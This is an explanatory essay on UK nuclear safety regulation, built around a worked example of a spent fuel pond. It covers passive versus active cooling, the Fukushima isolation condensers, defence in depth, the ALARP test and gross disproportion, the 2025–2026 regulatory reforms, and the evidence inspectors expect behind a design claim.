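In the passive loop on the pond, warm water rises on one side and cooler water sinks on the other. Engineers call this natural circulation. The pressure that drives it comes from the difference in density between the two columns of water:

driving pressure = (density of cool water − density of warm water) × gravity × height

Suppose the loop is 5 metres high, with water at 60°C on one side and 30°C on the other. The densities are about 983 and 996 kilograms per cubic metre, so the driving pressure is about 610 pascals, the pressure under 6 cm of water. A modest pump could supply 300,000 pascals, about 500 times as much.

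With so little pressure available, a small obstruction can stop the natural flow. A pocket of trapped gas that forced the water to climb an extra 10 cm would be enough, though it would hardly affect a pumped circuit. WENRA lists leaks and gas that does not condense among the things that engineers can usually neglect in active systems but that could stop a passive one from working. Its report also discusses check valves, which engineers may consider very unlikely to stick when a pump is pushing them open. That confidence may not be justified in a loop where the pressure is tiny and uncertain.

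The driving force also changes as the system works. If the temperature difference in the example fell from 30 to 15 degrees, the driving pressure would fall by more than half, and the loop would carry only about a third as much heat. This can be useful, because if the loop removes too little heat, the water gets warmer and flows faster, so the loop tends to settle at a steady temperature. The operator still has to show that the fuel is safe at that temperature.

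Conditions outside the system can matter just as much. A cooler on the roof works less well on a hot day, and WENRA also mentions moisture and particles in the air. A fire could warm the side of the loop that should stay cool. An earthquake could bend a pipe and reduce a natural flow too far, while a pumped system might keep working with the same damage. Designers can often protect an active system by choosing components that withstand these conditions, but a passive system may need the conditions themselves to stay within a narrow range.

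### Failure with nothing broken

Traditional reliability analysis mostly considers component failures. An analyst draws a "fault tree", which shows the combinations of failures that would disable a system, and adds up their probabilities. Passive systems can also fail with every component intact, which this method does not capture. *EPRI Guidance for Passive System Reliability Analysis* (Thornsbury, Howard and colleagues, 2026), written for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, explains that an unfavourable combination of temperatures, pressures and other conditions can stop a passive system from working.

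The pond shows why this makes reliability hard to estimate. Its fuel gives off 1 megawatt of heat. Suppose a computer model predicts that the loop can remove 1.2 megawatts under the worst conditions the safety case allows, and the prediction's error follows a bell curve. The chance that the loop cannot remove enough heat is then the area under the curve below 1 megawatt.

If the standard deviation of the error is 0.05 megawatts, the chance of failure is about 1 in 32,000. If the standard deviation is 0.1 megawatts, the chance is about 1 in 44. So doubling the uncertainty makes the estimated failure probability about 700 times higher, even though the pipes, the water and the predicted cooling are the same.

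Real analyses have the same difficulty. Thornsbury and colleagues report that including uncertainties about the model, its inputs and the surrounding conditions can change reliability estimates by orders of magnitude. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency survey, the United States noted that the uncertainty in a natural driving force can be as large as the predicted force itself. Some accidents that the best available model predicts will end safely could therefore damage the reactor core. Analysts can address this by repeating the calculation with the least favourable plausible values to see whether the cooling is still sufficient.

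This kind of uncertainty also weakens the usual remedy of adding a second system. A spare pump will probably work if the first fails because of a random defect, but a model that overestimates how well one loop removes heat will overestimate an identical second loop in the same way. The second loop still adds capacity, which may be enough, but the operator cannot treat the loops' failures as independent and multiply their probabilities.

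### Why passive systems are hard to test

Operators can test parts of many passive systems, but the system as a whole may only have to do its job during an accident, with a hot reactor, high pressure and perhaps steam leaking into the building. Nobody would create those conditions in a working plant to test the cooling.

Laboratories can build smaller versions, but these behave differently. A loop of half the height has half the driving pressure at the same temperatures. A narrower pipe also has more wall per litre of water, so it loses heat faster and has more friction for its size. An engineer can adjust the model to correct one of these distortions, but this often makes another worse. WENRA warns that the effects of scaling may be hard to characterise. It recommends testing whole systems as well as single parts, because the phenomena influence one another.

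The survey includes a Russian example, a version of the AES-2006 reactor with one passive system that removes heat from the steam generators and another that floods the core with water. In an accident with a leak of reactor coolant, gas that does not condense could get into the heat exchangers and make them less effective. The licensee had to build a special test rig to study this, and the results showed that the systems would still work well enough. The regulator therefore had evidence of their performance and did not have to trust them just because they were passive.

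Passive systems can also be difficult to test routinely. Some valves use a small explosive charge to open, so a full test destroys the valve. WENRA notes that experience from working plants may be limited too. Designers often add active systems to deal with ordinary disturbances, so the passive systems rarely operate. A passive system might go decades without operating, and so lack the long record of starts and failures that a pump builds up by running every week.

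### What reliability studies have found

Researchers have developed several methods for analysing such failures. The Reliability Methods for Passive Systems (RMPS) framework starts with an accident in which the plant needs the passive system. Analysts simulate the accident with a realistic computer model, identify the conditions that matter most, and set a threshold for failure, such as a maximum fuel temperature. They count the system as failed in any simulation that crosses the threshold, even if no component breaks.

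Another method, Assessment of Passive System Reliability (APSRA), maps the boundary between success and failure. For the pond, one axis could be the outside air temperature and another the amount of gas trapped in the loop. Analysts run many simulations to find which combinations make cooling inadequate, then estimate how likely those combinations are. This gives an explicit probability of failure, but it takes a lot of computing and depends on how well analysts know the likelihood of each condition.

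Thornsbury and colleagues describe EPRI's attempt to combine these ideas. Experts first rank the physical phenomena by importance. Analysts then run the detailed model a limited number of times and fit a simpler formula to its results, so they can test many more combinations with little computation. Finally, they add the probability of failure from physical conditions to the probability of equipment failure and human error. EPRI tried this on a simplified passive system for cooling a reactor's containment building, and Thornsbury and colleagues consider the results credible. They also found that no earlier method fully met the needs of advanced reactors. Regulators have usually treated such analyses as supplementary evidence and concentrated on whether a system has enough margin.

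Burgazzi and colleagues compared two complete reactor designs in a station blackout, an accident in which a plant loses its alternating-current power. The EPR removes decay heat with four separate active systems, each with its own pumps, while the AP1000 uses natural circulation. For both designs, the estimated frequency of core damage from a blackout was around 1 in 10 million per year.

The paper concludes that passive systems are about as safe as active systems, or even less safe, because weak driving forces and similar problems offset their expected advantages. The equal figures are decent evidence against reading the order as a ranking by reliability. They are weaker evidence about passive cooling itself, because they describe whole plants in only one type of accident and the passive estimate is subject to the modelling uncertainties that the paper emphasises.

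The result also fits a more modest version of ONR's argument, that a passive design may achieve the same reliability with less equipment to power and maintain. The EPR needed a lot of duplicated equipment to reach the same figure. Burgazzi and colleagues point out that the duplication makes the plant more complex and leaves it vulnerable to a single cause that disables all the copies, as flooding did at Fukushima.

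### People and automatic equipment

Automatic equipment can respond within seconds and does the same thing each time, whereas an operator who has to start a pump must first notice the alarm, work out what it means and choose the right response, perhaps while dozens of other alarms are sounding. Germany's rules reflect this difference. Germany told the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency that an accident analysis should in principle give no credit to manually started equipment during the first 30 minutes.

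This reasoning is strongest for fast accidents. In the pond, the fuel stays covered for days after the pumps stop, so staff have time to check their diagnosis, call for help and correct a mistake. An automatic pump is still useful, but its reliability advantage over a well-organised team should be much smaller than in an accident that unfolds in minutes. People can also improvise when a fault occurs that the designers did not foresee.

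Automatic equipment can fail by starting when it should not. WENRA's example is a passive feature that opens unexpectedly and releases the pressure in a reactor's cooling circuit. Finland and Russia require operators to analyse the unintended start of every safety system, whether active or passive.

Passive systems are also vulnerable to human error, but much of it occurs before an accident. A designer can misjudge the flow in a pipe, a builder can leave a tool inside it, and maintenance staff can shut a valve and forget to reopen it. Such mistakes may stay hidden for years if the system rarely operates. During an accident, staff still have to check whether the system is working, and WENRA notes that the instruments, lighting and ventilation they need usually require a reliable, continuous power supply. A plant with passive cooling may therefore still need electricity, although much less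 than one that relies on large pumps.

### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi

The core of Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan melted even though the reactor had a passive cooling system, made up of two isolation condensers. Steam from the reactor rose into tubes inside a tank of cool water, condensed, and drained back into the reactor under gravity, so the system needed no pump. The ESBWR, a newer reactor design, has a system of the same general type, which Burgazzi and colleagues say should cool the reactor for at least 72 hours without operators or alternating-current power.

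When the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the reactor shut down and both condensers started automatically within minutes. They cooled the reactor faster than the 55°C per hour that the operating procedures allowed, so the operators stopped them. The operators then controlled the pressure by opening and closing a valve on one condenser. That valve happened to be closed when the tsunami arrived, less than an hour after the earthquake, and flooded the plant's electrical equipment, including the batteries that powered the controls.

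The loss of power also affected a circuit that detected broken condenser pipes, which could release radioactive steam outside the containment. Without power, the circuit signalled the isolation valves to close, as if a pipe had broken. The designers intended this as the safe response, and it would have been if a pipe had broken. In this accident, closing the valves was the wrong response because the pipes were probably intact and the reactor needed cooling.

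The control room had also lost its instruments, so the operators could not tell whether the valves were open. Managers believed for hours that a condenser was still working. When some battery power returned that evening, the operators opened the valves and saw steam, but they soon closed one again because they feared the tank was running dry. When the plant's owner, TEPCO, checked in October 2011, the tanks were still 65% and 85% full.

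Natural circulation in the condensers worked almost too well while their valves were open. The condensers failed because they still depended on valves, signals, battery power and people who knew what state the system was in. This supports the first step of ONR's argument, that each dependency adds a way to fail. It also shows why the draft is right to separate fully passive measures from those that need an active start.

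WENRA's report applies the same distinction by examining a passive system's start-up separately from its performance once running. At unit 1, it would have been more useful for an inspector to ask what would happen to the valves if all the electricity failed than to ask only whether gravity could return enough water, which would have got a reassuring answer. Finland tells designers who cannot rely on inherent safety to prefer equipment that moves to a safer state when it loses power. At unit 1, however, the safer state depended on whether a pipe had broken, and a valve without power cannot respond to new signals.

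At Unit 2, the reactor next door, a pump driven by steam from the reactor kept cooling the core for about three days. Operators had started it by hand shortly before they lost power. This manually started active system, third in the list, therefore lasted much longer than the condenser, which most engineers would call passive. Luck played a large part, since the pump was already running when the power failed, whereas the condenser valve was shut. One accident is weak evidence of either system's average reliability, but it shows that the outcome can depend heavily on details the ranking leaves out.

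### A presumption about design choices

The order works best as a default for choosing between designs. A designer should first look for a passive way to deliver a safety function, and have a good reason for choosing something lower on the list. An inspector can ask why a function needs a pump, and then why the pump needs a person to start it. The designer may have a convincing answer, such as test results showing that the pump would cope with conditions in which natural circulation might stop. A design that uses a passive measure can also keep active ones.

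The presumption is very strong when the alternative to a concrete shield is a rule that workers must keep their distance. It is also strong when the choice is between automatic and manual equipment and an accident leaves only minutes to act. It is much weaker when the choice is between natural circulation and several well-tested pumps with separate power supplies.

Regulators assess a safety measure's reliability separately from its place in the order. In its reply to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the UK said that inspectors let operators claim no better than one failure in 100,000 demands, even for very simple safety systems, and expect a worse figure for moderately complex ones. Operators may be able to use a different kind of argument for the reliability of passive structures such as a reactor's pressure vessel, but a passive cooling system is not exempt from the limit just because it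 is passive.

Finland and Russia consider how likely a component is to fail, as well as whether it is classed as passive. Designers normally have to assume that one component fails at the worst possible time. Russia lets them exempt a passive component with no moving parts from this assumption only if its failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. Finland relaxes its requirement for spare decay-heat removal equipment only where the passive components are very unlikely to fail.

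For the pond, the order is a good reason to consider the valveless loop before buying a second pump. The choice between them depends on how much heat the loop can remove on a hot day with some gas in the pipes, and on whether the error in the prediction is closer to 0.05 or 0.1 megawatts.

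## How defence in depth and reasonable practicability limit the order

Suppose tests show that the valveless loop can cool the spent fuel pond on a hot day with some gas in the pipes. The operator then has a passive measure, at the top of ONR's order. Defence in depth limits that order because an inspector will still want to know what protects the fuel if the loop fails, and the answer will probably involve measures from lower down the list. The legal test of reasonable practicability also limits it, because the operator may be able to justify building something else if the loop is very expensive.

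### Five levels of protection

Defence in depth means having several independent barriers, so that if one fails, the next makes up for it. ONR gives it a separate principle, EKP.3 (KP.4 in the 2026 draft), which adopts five levels from the IAEA's standards. The pond examples below are only illustrations.

| Level | Aim | Example at the pond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent failures and abnormal operation | Thick walls, and a limit on how much hot fuel the pond may hold |
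| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | Alarms for temperature and water level |
| 3 | Control the faults that the design should withstand | The valveless loop or a standby pump |
| 4 | Control more severe conditions and limit an accident | A fire engine that can refill the pond |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a large release | Sheltering or evacuating people nearby |

Because the levels describe when a measure acts, most of them can contain passive, active and administrative measures. An evacuation always depends heavily on people following procedures, so an operator who accepted only passive measures would have almost no measures at level 5.

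ONR added a note to the order to clarify that providing a safety measure near the top does not rule out lower measures that contribute to defence in depth. The draft keeps this note.

A low-ranked addition can be better than a higher-ranked one. Suppose the loop fails once in every 1,000 times the pond needs it. The operator could add a second, identical loop or train a team to refill the pond with a hose. If a tenth of the first loop's failures have a cause that would disable both loops, such as an error in the heat calculation, the two loops fail together about once in 10,000 demands. Even a team that fails one time in 20 would be the better addition if its failures are independent of the loop's, because the loop and the team would then fail together only once in 20,000 demands.

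The team loses this advantage if an earthquake could both break the loop and block the road to the pond. Independence therefore often matters more than rank, but it is also harder to achieve. ONR asks for independent levels only "as far as practicable". Where shared causes of failure prevent a system from being reliable enough, ONR expects at least two independent safety measures.

Under paragraph 156 of the 2014 SAPs, mitigation is no substitute for prevention, and that rule applies to these levels too. ONR's *Fundamental Principles of safety assessment* (2023) adds that operators should not use mitigation to justify relaxing the earlier levels. At the pond, for example, an excellent evacuation plan would not justify a thin wall. ONR leaves the explicit rule out of the 2026 draft.

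The number of barriers that defence in depth requires depends on how much can go wrong. A store of lightly contaminated clothing needs far fewer than a reactor. An operator can always think of one more barrier, so there has to be some rule for when to stop.

### The legal test for stopping

In Britain, risks must be reduced to a level that is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal interpreted "reasonably practicable" by comparing the risk with the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The employer must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

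Under this test, the law may require a precaution that costs £2 million and averts £1 million of harm, even though it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The courts have not fixed how far the cost must exceed the benefit before a precaution is no longer required. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* repeats figures that John Locke, a former head of HSE, gave in evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry. Locke suggested that a precaution could be required at up to three times the benefit for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about twice the benefit when the risk was low and about ten times when it was higher.

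Most safety cases do not need this calculation. ONR treats the test as mainly qualitative and asks what more the operator could do and why it should not do so. A cost-benefit analysis can support the answer, but it cannot be the whole argument or justify poor engineering. Profit lost during a shutdown counts as a cost, but an operator has to meet the same standard whether or not it can afford the precaution.

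For familiar hazards, relevant good practice often settles what is reasonably practicable. "Good" means good enough to satisfy the law, which may be less than the best practice. Approved codes of practice carry the most weight in court, followed by published regulatory guidance, other written standards and finally unwritten industry custom. Operators should not use a cost-benefit analysis to reject good practice unless their alternative is at least as good. If passive loops became standard on new ponds, an operator proposing pumps would have to show that they were at least as safe, and the price of a loop would matter much less.

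### Unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risks

Regulators also divide risks into three regions by size, using a framework that HSE first published in 1988. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is *unacceptable*. A risk below 1 in a million is *broadly acceptable* for either group. Risks in between are *tolerable*, meaning society will generally live with them in return for some benefit.

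ONR uses these regions mainly to decide where to direct its attention. The duty to reduce risks applies in all three. An operator that ignores a cheap precaution can break the law even if the risk is broadly acceptable. An old plant can meet the ALARP test and still have an unacceptable risk, because nobody can reasonably reduce it further. ONR may then consider shutting the plant down.

### Where the order enters an ALARP argument

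The order has a fairly small role in the ALARP guide. ONR expects operators to make "proportionate use" of inherently safe design. It prefers eliminating a hazard to reducing it, and reducing it to controlling it. Among controls, it prefers robust engineering to administrative measures, and measures that protect everyone to those that protect one person, such as a breathing mask. This list does not rank passive equipment above active equipment.

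According to an appendix on comparing options, a good comparison should give priority to inherently safer designs and passive features, start with the safest option, and end with the safest one that is reasonably practicable. In effect, the operator uses the order to decide where to start and gross disproportion to decide how far down the list it may go. An operator who never considered a passive loop has a weak case, even if a pump is the right choice.

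### A loop or a pump, in a new plant and an old one

The following example uses invented figures. Without backup cooling, the pond would have a serious accident once in 100,000 years on average. The accident would cause £20 billion of harm, including deaths, evacuation and clean-up, or an average of £200,000 a year. A standby pump would cut the frequency to once in a million years, and a passive loop to once in 5 million years.

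In a new plant that will run for 60 years, the pump costs £7 million, including maintenance, and the loop costs £8.5 million. In an old plant with 10 years left, the pump costs £6 million, but the loop costs £20 million because builders would have to cut through thick concrete close to the stored fuel.

The harm that each option averts is:

harm averted = reduction in yearly accident frequency × £20 billion × years of operation

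| Choice | Harm averted | Cost | Cost ÷ harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plant: pump instead of no backup | £10.8 million | £7 million | 0.6 |
| New plant: loop instead of pump | £0.96 million extra | £1.5 million extra | 1.6 |
| Old plant: pump instead of no backup | £1.8 million | £6 million | 3.3 |
| Old plant: loop instead of pump | £0.16 million extra | £14 million extra | 88 |

In the new plant, the loop costs 1.6 times as much as the extra harm it averts. That ratio is below the lowest of Locke's factors, so the extra cost is not grossly disproportionate and the operator should build the loop. In the old plant, the ratio is 88, far above all of Locke's factors, so the operator can reject the loop.

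The case for the old plant's pump is less clear. Before the operator adds any backup, a neighbour's yearly risk of death from this accident is at most 1 in 100,000, in the middle of the tolerable region. Locke's factor would be between two and ten, so a ratio of 3.3 might or might not be grossly disproportionate. The law could therefore require the active measure in a plant where it does not require the passive one.

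The ratio for the loop is 56 times higher in the old plant. The shorter remaining life accounts for a factor of six, and the difficulty of the building work accounts for the rest. The work could also cause an accident. If the chance of that were 1 in 100,000, the expected harm would be £200,000, more than the £160,000 of harm the loop would prevent compared with the pump. The loop would then make the old pond less safe than the pump would, even if the loop were free.

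An operator could misuse this reasoning by claiming that a plant will close soon and then keeping it open. If the old plant ran for 20 years, the pump's ratio would fall from 3.3 to 1.7, ignoring the extra maintenance, and would no longer justify leaving the pump out. ONR therefore accepts arguments based mainly on a short remaining life only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed. Otherwise, the operator has to assume that the plant will run for at least ten more years. The operator should also look for partial improvements, such as a better hose connection.

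The result for the new plant depends on the loop being five times as reliable as the pump. If the loop is only as reliable as the pump, the extra £1.5 million buys no additional safety. Reliability estimates for passive systems can be wrong by more than a factor of five, so a ratio of 1.6 is much less secure than a ratio of 88. The calculation also gives harm averted in 50 years the same weight as harm averted tomorrow. Discounting future harm would weaken the case for the loop.

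### The Taskforce's criticism

How far costs may exceed benefits became a political question in November 2025. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) called the UK the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. John Fingleton, an economist, led the independent Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the Prime Minister had set up to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper without compromising safety. The review found that the causes of high costs included overlapping regulators, weak incentives for companies to save money, and regulators' decisions that were often out of proportion to the risk.

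Fingleton thinks much of this happens through relevant good practice. Operators treat ONR's guidance as requirements because complying usually looks easier than arguing. Some mistakenly call it "regulatory" good practice. When a new plant includes an extra precaution, inspectors and operators may come to expect it in the next one, even though the risk has not grown. The preference for passive measures could encourage this, since a passive feature on one design is an obvious thing to ask for on another.

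One of Fingleton's examples is an expensive change to the ventilation filters of a proposed reactor, the ABWR, which reduced the dose from its emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. In another, the Atomic Weapons Establishment pressed for more proportionate earthquake protection and got it, saving about £94 million and nine months. This suggests that operators cause some of the excess by not challenging requirements. The review does not directly cite the evidence for its case studies, partly so that people could speak openly. The cases make it plausible that regulation is sometimes wasteful, but they are weak evidence of how often.

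Fingleton's review also recommends replacing the legal test of gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate, based on the hazard, its likelihood, the scale of harm, the cost, and whether a precaution might prevent a desirable activity. Fingleton argues that the courts have been inconsistent, and quotes a Supreme Court judgment in which Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording".

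Under such a test, the operator of the new pond could probably choose the pump, because the loop's extra cost exceeds the extra harm it averts. But Fingleton reports that the industry already uses a factor of only one for risks at the Basic Safety Objective, the level where inspectors stop pressing for improvements, and a factor of ten at the boundary of unacceptable risk. If so, the new test might change little for very safe plants and have its largest effect on riskier ones, where the law is now strictest.

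### The government's response and ONR's changes

In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), the UK government was more cautious about the legal test than Fingleton's Taskforce. Ministers said they would define "gross disproportion" in legislation, whereas the Taskforce wanted to replace it. They planned to consult by the summer and finish before the end of 2026.

Fingleton also proposed that ministers direct ONR to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless there were strong reasons not to. The government first asked an expert panel to define the regions of risk for the nuclear sector and clarify what regulators should expect below the lower boundary. The panel was due to report by June 2026, but ONR was still waiting for its findings in late July. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported on 30 September that clarifications of risk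 definitions were more than 90 days late. The Centre for British Progress, which had tracked the reforms, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations.

ONR has moved faster and does not seem to dispute the diagnosis. In Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), it explains its response and describes a framework that had become more process-heavy than the risks warranted. Three of ONR's changes affect how much force the order has.

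The first is the graded approach (KP.1 in the draft), which matches the safety demonstration to the risk. If the hazard is high or the risk is uncertain, ONR bases the demonstration on the hazard instead, so a novel passive system could need extensive evidence even if its estimated risk is very low.

The second change replaces Basic Safety Objectives with Regulatory Focus Levels, which inspectors apply only if the risk estimate is credible. For an individual's risk of death from accidents, the level is 1 in a million per year. The pump in the new plant already meets this, so an inspector looking only at individual risk would not press for the loop, even though the operator's legal duty might still require it. If the accident could eventually kill 100 or more people, the level is 1 in 10 million. Neither the pump nor the loop meets that level, so the inspector could still ask for more.

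The third is a new policy, *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*, which is also covered on the page carrying Wangmo's article. ONR emphasises there that good practice is a regulatory concept not prescribed by law, and lists sources that inspectors may consider. The draft SAPs reflect this. ONR treated the SAPs as relevant good practice in its October 2025 ALARP guide, but in the draft it calls most of them a source of "potential good practice", subject to their relevance. This slightly weakens the order, because an operator that prefers a pump can more easily argue that the preference for passive measures is not relevant to its plant.

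### Objections to the reforms

The new levels for radiation doses are harder to reconcile with ONR's claim that its policy on good practice does not lower standards. The government keeps the "linear no-threshold" model, in which the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, however small. A common international estimate is that each sievert adds about a 5% risk of fatal cancer. On that basis, the old objective of 0.02 millisieverts a year for a person off the site gives a risk of 1 in a million, which is the boundary of "broadly acceptable". The new level of 0.1 millisieverts gives 5 in a million.

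In the draft, ONR still puts the boundary for broadly acceptable risk at 1 in a million and says the Regulatory Focus Levels mark it. For this dose, both can be right only if ONR has changed its estimate of the cancer risk. ONR defends the new levels as proportionate, which is a reasonable argument about where inspectors should spend their time but does not show that a risk of 5 in a million is broadly acceptable.

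The UK government called the old figure overly conservative because an average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The comparison shows that the dose is small, but people may reasonably object more to a risk that a company imposes on them than to one from natural rocks. Even so, ONR could be right that reducing such doses is a poor use of money. The same money might prevent more harm elsewhere, though the reforms don't ensure that anyone would spend it that way.

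It is also unclear how much cheaper the reforms would make nuclear power. The government blames part of the high cost on the 22 years between the start-up of Sizewell B and the start of work at Hinkley Point C, when skilled workers retired or left. Fingleton acknowledges that regulation is only one factor and that the sector has an excellent safety record. Supporters of reform can take that record as a sign that there is room to cut regulation, while critics can just as easily attribute it to the caution that the reforms would reduce.

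Another worry is independence. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK reforms nuclear regulation*, the government, the regulators and industry representatives jointly wrote nine principles for applying ALARP and its environmental counterpart. It makes sense to consult operators because they understand their plants. But they also save money when the test becomes easier to pass, and people living near a plant have no comparable role.

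Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, who study energy policy at the University of Sussex, have argued for years that governments support civil nuclear power partly to maintain the skills and suppliers that nuclear submarines need. If so, official comparisons of costs and benefits may leave out one of the main reasons for building reactors. The Taskforce did not test this possibility, because it took the government's commitment to civil and military nuclear programmes as given. But a witness speaking for it did tell a UK Parliament committee that its report was also about national security, including the nuclear deterrent.

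A planned change to ONR's powers makes the criticism more important. In the ALARP guide, ONR says it currently has no authority to weigh factors such as "defence of the realm" or "keeping the lights on". The government intends to let it consider national security, climate and economic growth. An inspector deciding whether the pond needs a £20 million loop might then have to consider a military benefit that the public cannot examine.

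Stirling and Johnstone's argument is mainly about why governments want reactors, so it doesn't show whether a particular precaution is worth its cost. The ABWR's extra filters might have been a waste of money whatever the government's motives were. But if ministers want ONR to weigh military benefits, there is a good case for making it publish how much weight it gave those benefits in each decision.

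## The evidence an inspector expects behind a design claim

Suppose the operator of the spent fuel pond decides to build the valveless loop. The loop is at the top of the order of preference, but this does not show that it will work, so the operator makes a specific claim in the safety case. If every pump stops, the loop will keep the pond below 80°C on a 35°C day, and it will fail to do so no more than once in 10,000 demands. (These figures are invented. The limit of 80°C is there to protect the concrete walls from heat.)

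An inspector will want evidence for both the temperature and the failure rate. The amount needed depends on how heavily the pond relies on the loop.

### Category and class

Operators work this out in two steps, which ONR sets out in principles ECS.1 and ECS.2 (ECS.2 and ECS.4 in the draft). They first put each safety function in a category from A to C by its importance, then put each safety measure in a class from 1 to 3 by its role in delivering the function.

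| Grade | Safety function | Safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| A or 1 | Plays a principal role in nuclear safety | Is a principal means of delivering a Category A function |
| B or 2 | Makes a significant contribution to nuclear safety | Contributes significantly to a Category A function, or is a principal means of delivering a Category B function |
| C or 3 | Makes any other contribution | Makes any other contribution |

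The category depends mainly on how bad the consequences would be if nothing delivered the function and how likely the plant is to need it. Operators ignore spare equipment at this stage, so heat removal would be in the same category whether a pond had four pumps or one. Here it would probably be Category A, because a long failure could uncover the fuel.

If the loop is the main protection once the pumps stop, it belongs in Class 1. If a standby pump is the main protection and the loop only helps, the same pipes could be in Class 2. ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, links each class to a range of failure rates: one failure in 10 to 100 demands for Class 3, one in 100 to 1,000 for Class 2, and one in 1,000 to 100,000 for Class 1. The operator's claim of one in 10,000 therefore calls for a Class 1 loop.

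According to ONR's *Design Safety Assurance* (2023), the class then influences the loop's design methods, materials, purchasing, fabrication, maintenance and inspections. Designers have limited time and money, so they should concentrate on the hazards that could do the most harm. Operators may use a different grading scheme, and inspectors have a separate guide to the subject, ONR's *Categorisation of safety functions and classification of structures, systems and components (SSCs)* (2025).

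### Does a passive measure need less proof?

Neither edition of ONR's SAPs puts a measure in a lower class for being passive. The class depends on factors including the category of the function, what the measure's failure could cause, and how soon after a fault the plant needs it. In the draft, ONR expects operators to classify passive equipment, active equipment and human actions by the same rules. In another guide, ONR says that the more significant the hazard, the more dependable the protection must be.

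In paragraph 194 of the 2014 edition, ONR expects the choice of a safety measure to take into account both the order of preference and the category. A very important function is therefore presumably a stronger reason to look for a passive measure, but finding one does not make the function less important.

Paragraph 396 applies the principles for safety systems to both passive and active systems, but allows that some may not apply to a passive system because of its inherent features. This mostly removes questions that would make no sense for such a system. For example, the loop has no start signal, so the operator does not have to show that a sensor will send one.

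The *Safety systems* guide also lets inspectors take account of heavy passive items, such as radiation shielding, before they work out what other protection the plant needs. But the shielding must be certain to be there, the fault must not be able to damage it, and it must work simply by being present. The loop would fail the last condition, because its water has to flow. ONR also accepts arguments that the failure of certain structures, typically passive ones, is unlikely enough to discount, but it expects more evidence for them than for ordinary equipment.

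A passive measure can still be less work to justify. Under the 2014 edition, the services that support a safety measure normally count as part of it and share its class. The operator of a Class 1 pump therefore normally has to justify its power supply to Class 1 as well, whereas the passive loop doesn't need one.

Under the single failure criterion, EDR.4 (EDS.6 in the draft), no single random failure "anywhere within the systems" that deliver a function should prevent its delivery. A system that is the principal means of delivering a Category A function should meet this criterion other than in exceptional circumstances. The principle contains no exemption for passive parts, and one leaking pipe could disable a loop, so the operator would probably need two loops.

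### Codes, then a heated test

The most straightforward evidence is that the loop follows established codes and standards, as ECS.3 expects (ECS.7 in the draft). For Class 1 equipment, these should preferably be nuclear-specific. Compliance should be fairly easy to show for the pipes, welds and supports, because engineers have built a lot of pipework. The pipe walls also keep slightly radioactive pond water away from the cooler on the roof, and a hole could compromise both this containment and the cooling. The operator therefore cannot treat the two functions as independent, and the codes must suit the more important one.

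Meeting a code for pipe strength does not show that enough water will flow through the pipes. Where no suitable code exists, the operator should adapt one for similar equipment with similar importance to safety (ECS.4). If there is no such code to adapt, the operator can use experience, tests, analysis or a combination (ECS.5), but the evidence still has to match the loop's class. The draft keeps both options within ECS.7.

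The operator then has to *qualify* the loop, which means confirming that it will do its job in all the conditions the safety case covers, throughout its life (EQU.1, or ECS.9 in the draft). In paragraph 176, ONR expects a physical demonstration that individual items can perform under those conditions and within the required time. The operator could build a full-height copy of the loop, supply a megawatt of heat with electric heaters, warm the air around the cooler to 35°C and let some gas into the pipes. Such a test is much easier for a pond than for a reactor, because the water is below boiling point and at ordinary pressure.

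The draft asks for a physical demonstration only "where practical". This may change less than it seems to, since the 2014 edition already accepted extra analysis for components that nobody could test under the worst conditions. The draft also applies the demonstration to the safety measure instead of "individual items". This second change could matter more for passive cooling, because every pipe and tank might pass its own test while the complete loop moved too little water.

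### A failure rate that nobody can measure

The claim of one failure in 10,000 demands is harder to support. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below about 3/n. The operator would therefore need about 30,000 successful tests, which would take 82 years at one a day. The result would apply only to the conditions tested.

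Under ERL.1 (EDS.1 in the draft), a reliability claim should allow for the novelty of the equipment, the relevance of past experience, and uncertainty about operating conditions, physical data and design methods. A claim about a new type of cooling loop could be weak on all of these points. If there are no reliability data, the operator should examine all the relevant science, look at how regulators and engineers treated comparable cases, and keep up with new information (paragraph 191). Complex equipment may also need an independent assessment. In EDS.1, ONR drops this list and instead asks the operator to examine the evidence and its limitations and record the examination in the safety case.

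For the loop, the reliability claim depends heavily on the computer model that predicts how much heat it removes.

### Checking the model

ONR's AV principles cover models and data. The operator should validate a model for each use, preferably against experiments that closely resemble the plant (AV.2, or AV.1 in the draft). It should not extend data beyond their valid range without good reason (AV.3, or AV.2 in the draft). It should find out how much the results depend on the assumptions (AV.6, or AV.4 in the draft).

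The loop shows how these expectations fit together. It has no valves, so it runs all the time, and the operator can measure it on an ordinary day. Suppose the pond is 15 degrees warmer than the outside air and the loop removes 0.23 megawatts. With the pond at 80°C on a 35°C day, the difference would be 45 degrees. The operator's model uses this formula:

heat removed = 0.23 megawatts × (temperature difference ÷ 15)^1.5

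The result is 1.2 megawatts, comfortably more than the 1 megawatt that the fuel gives off. The pond would settle at about 75°C.

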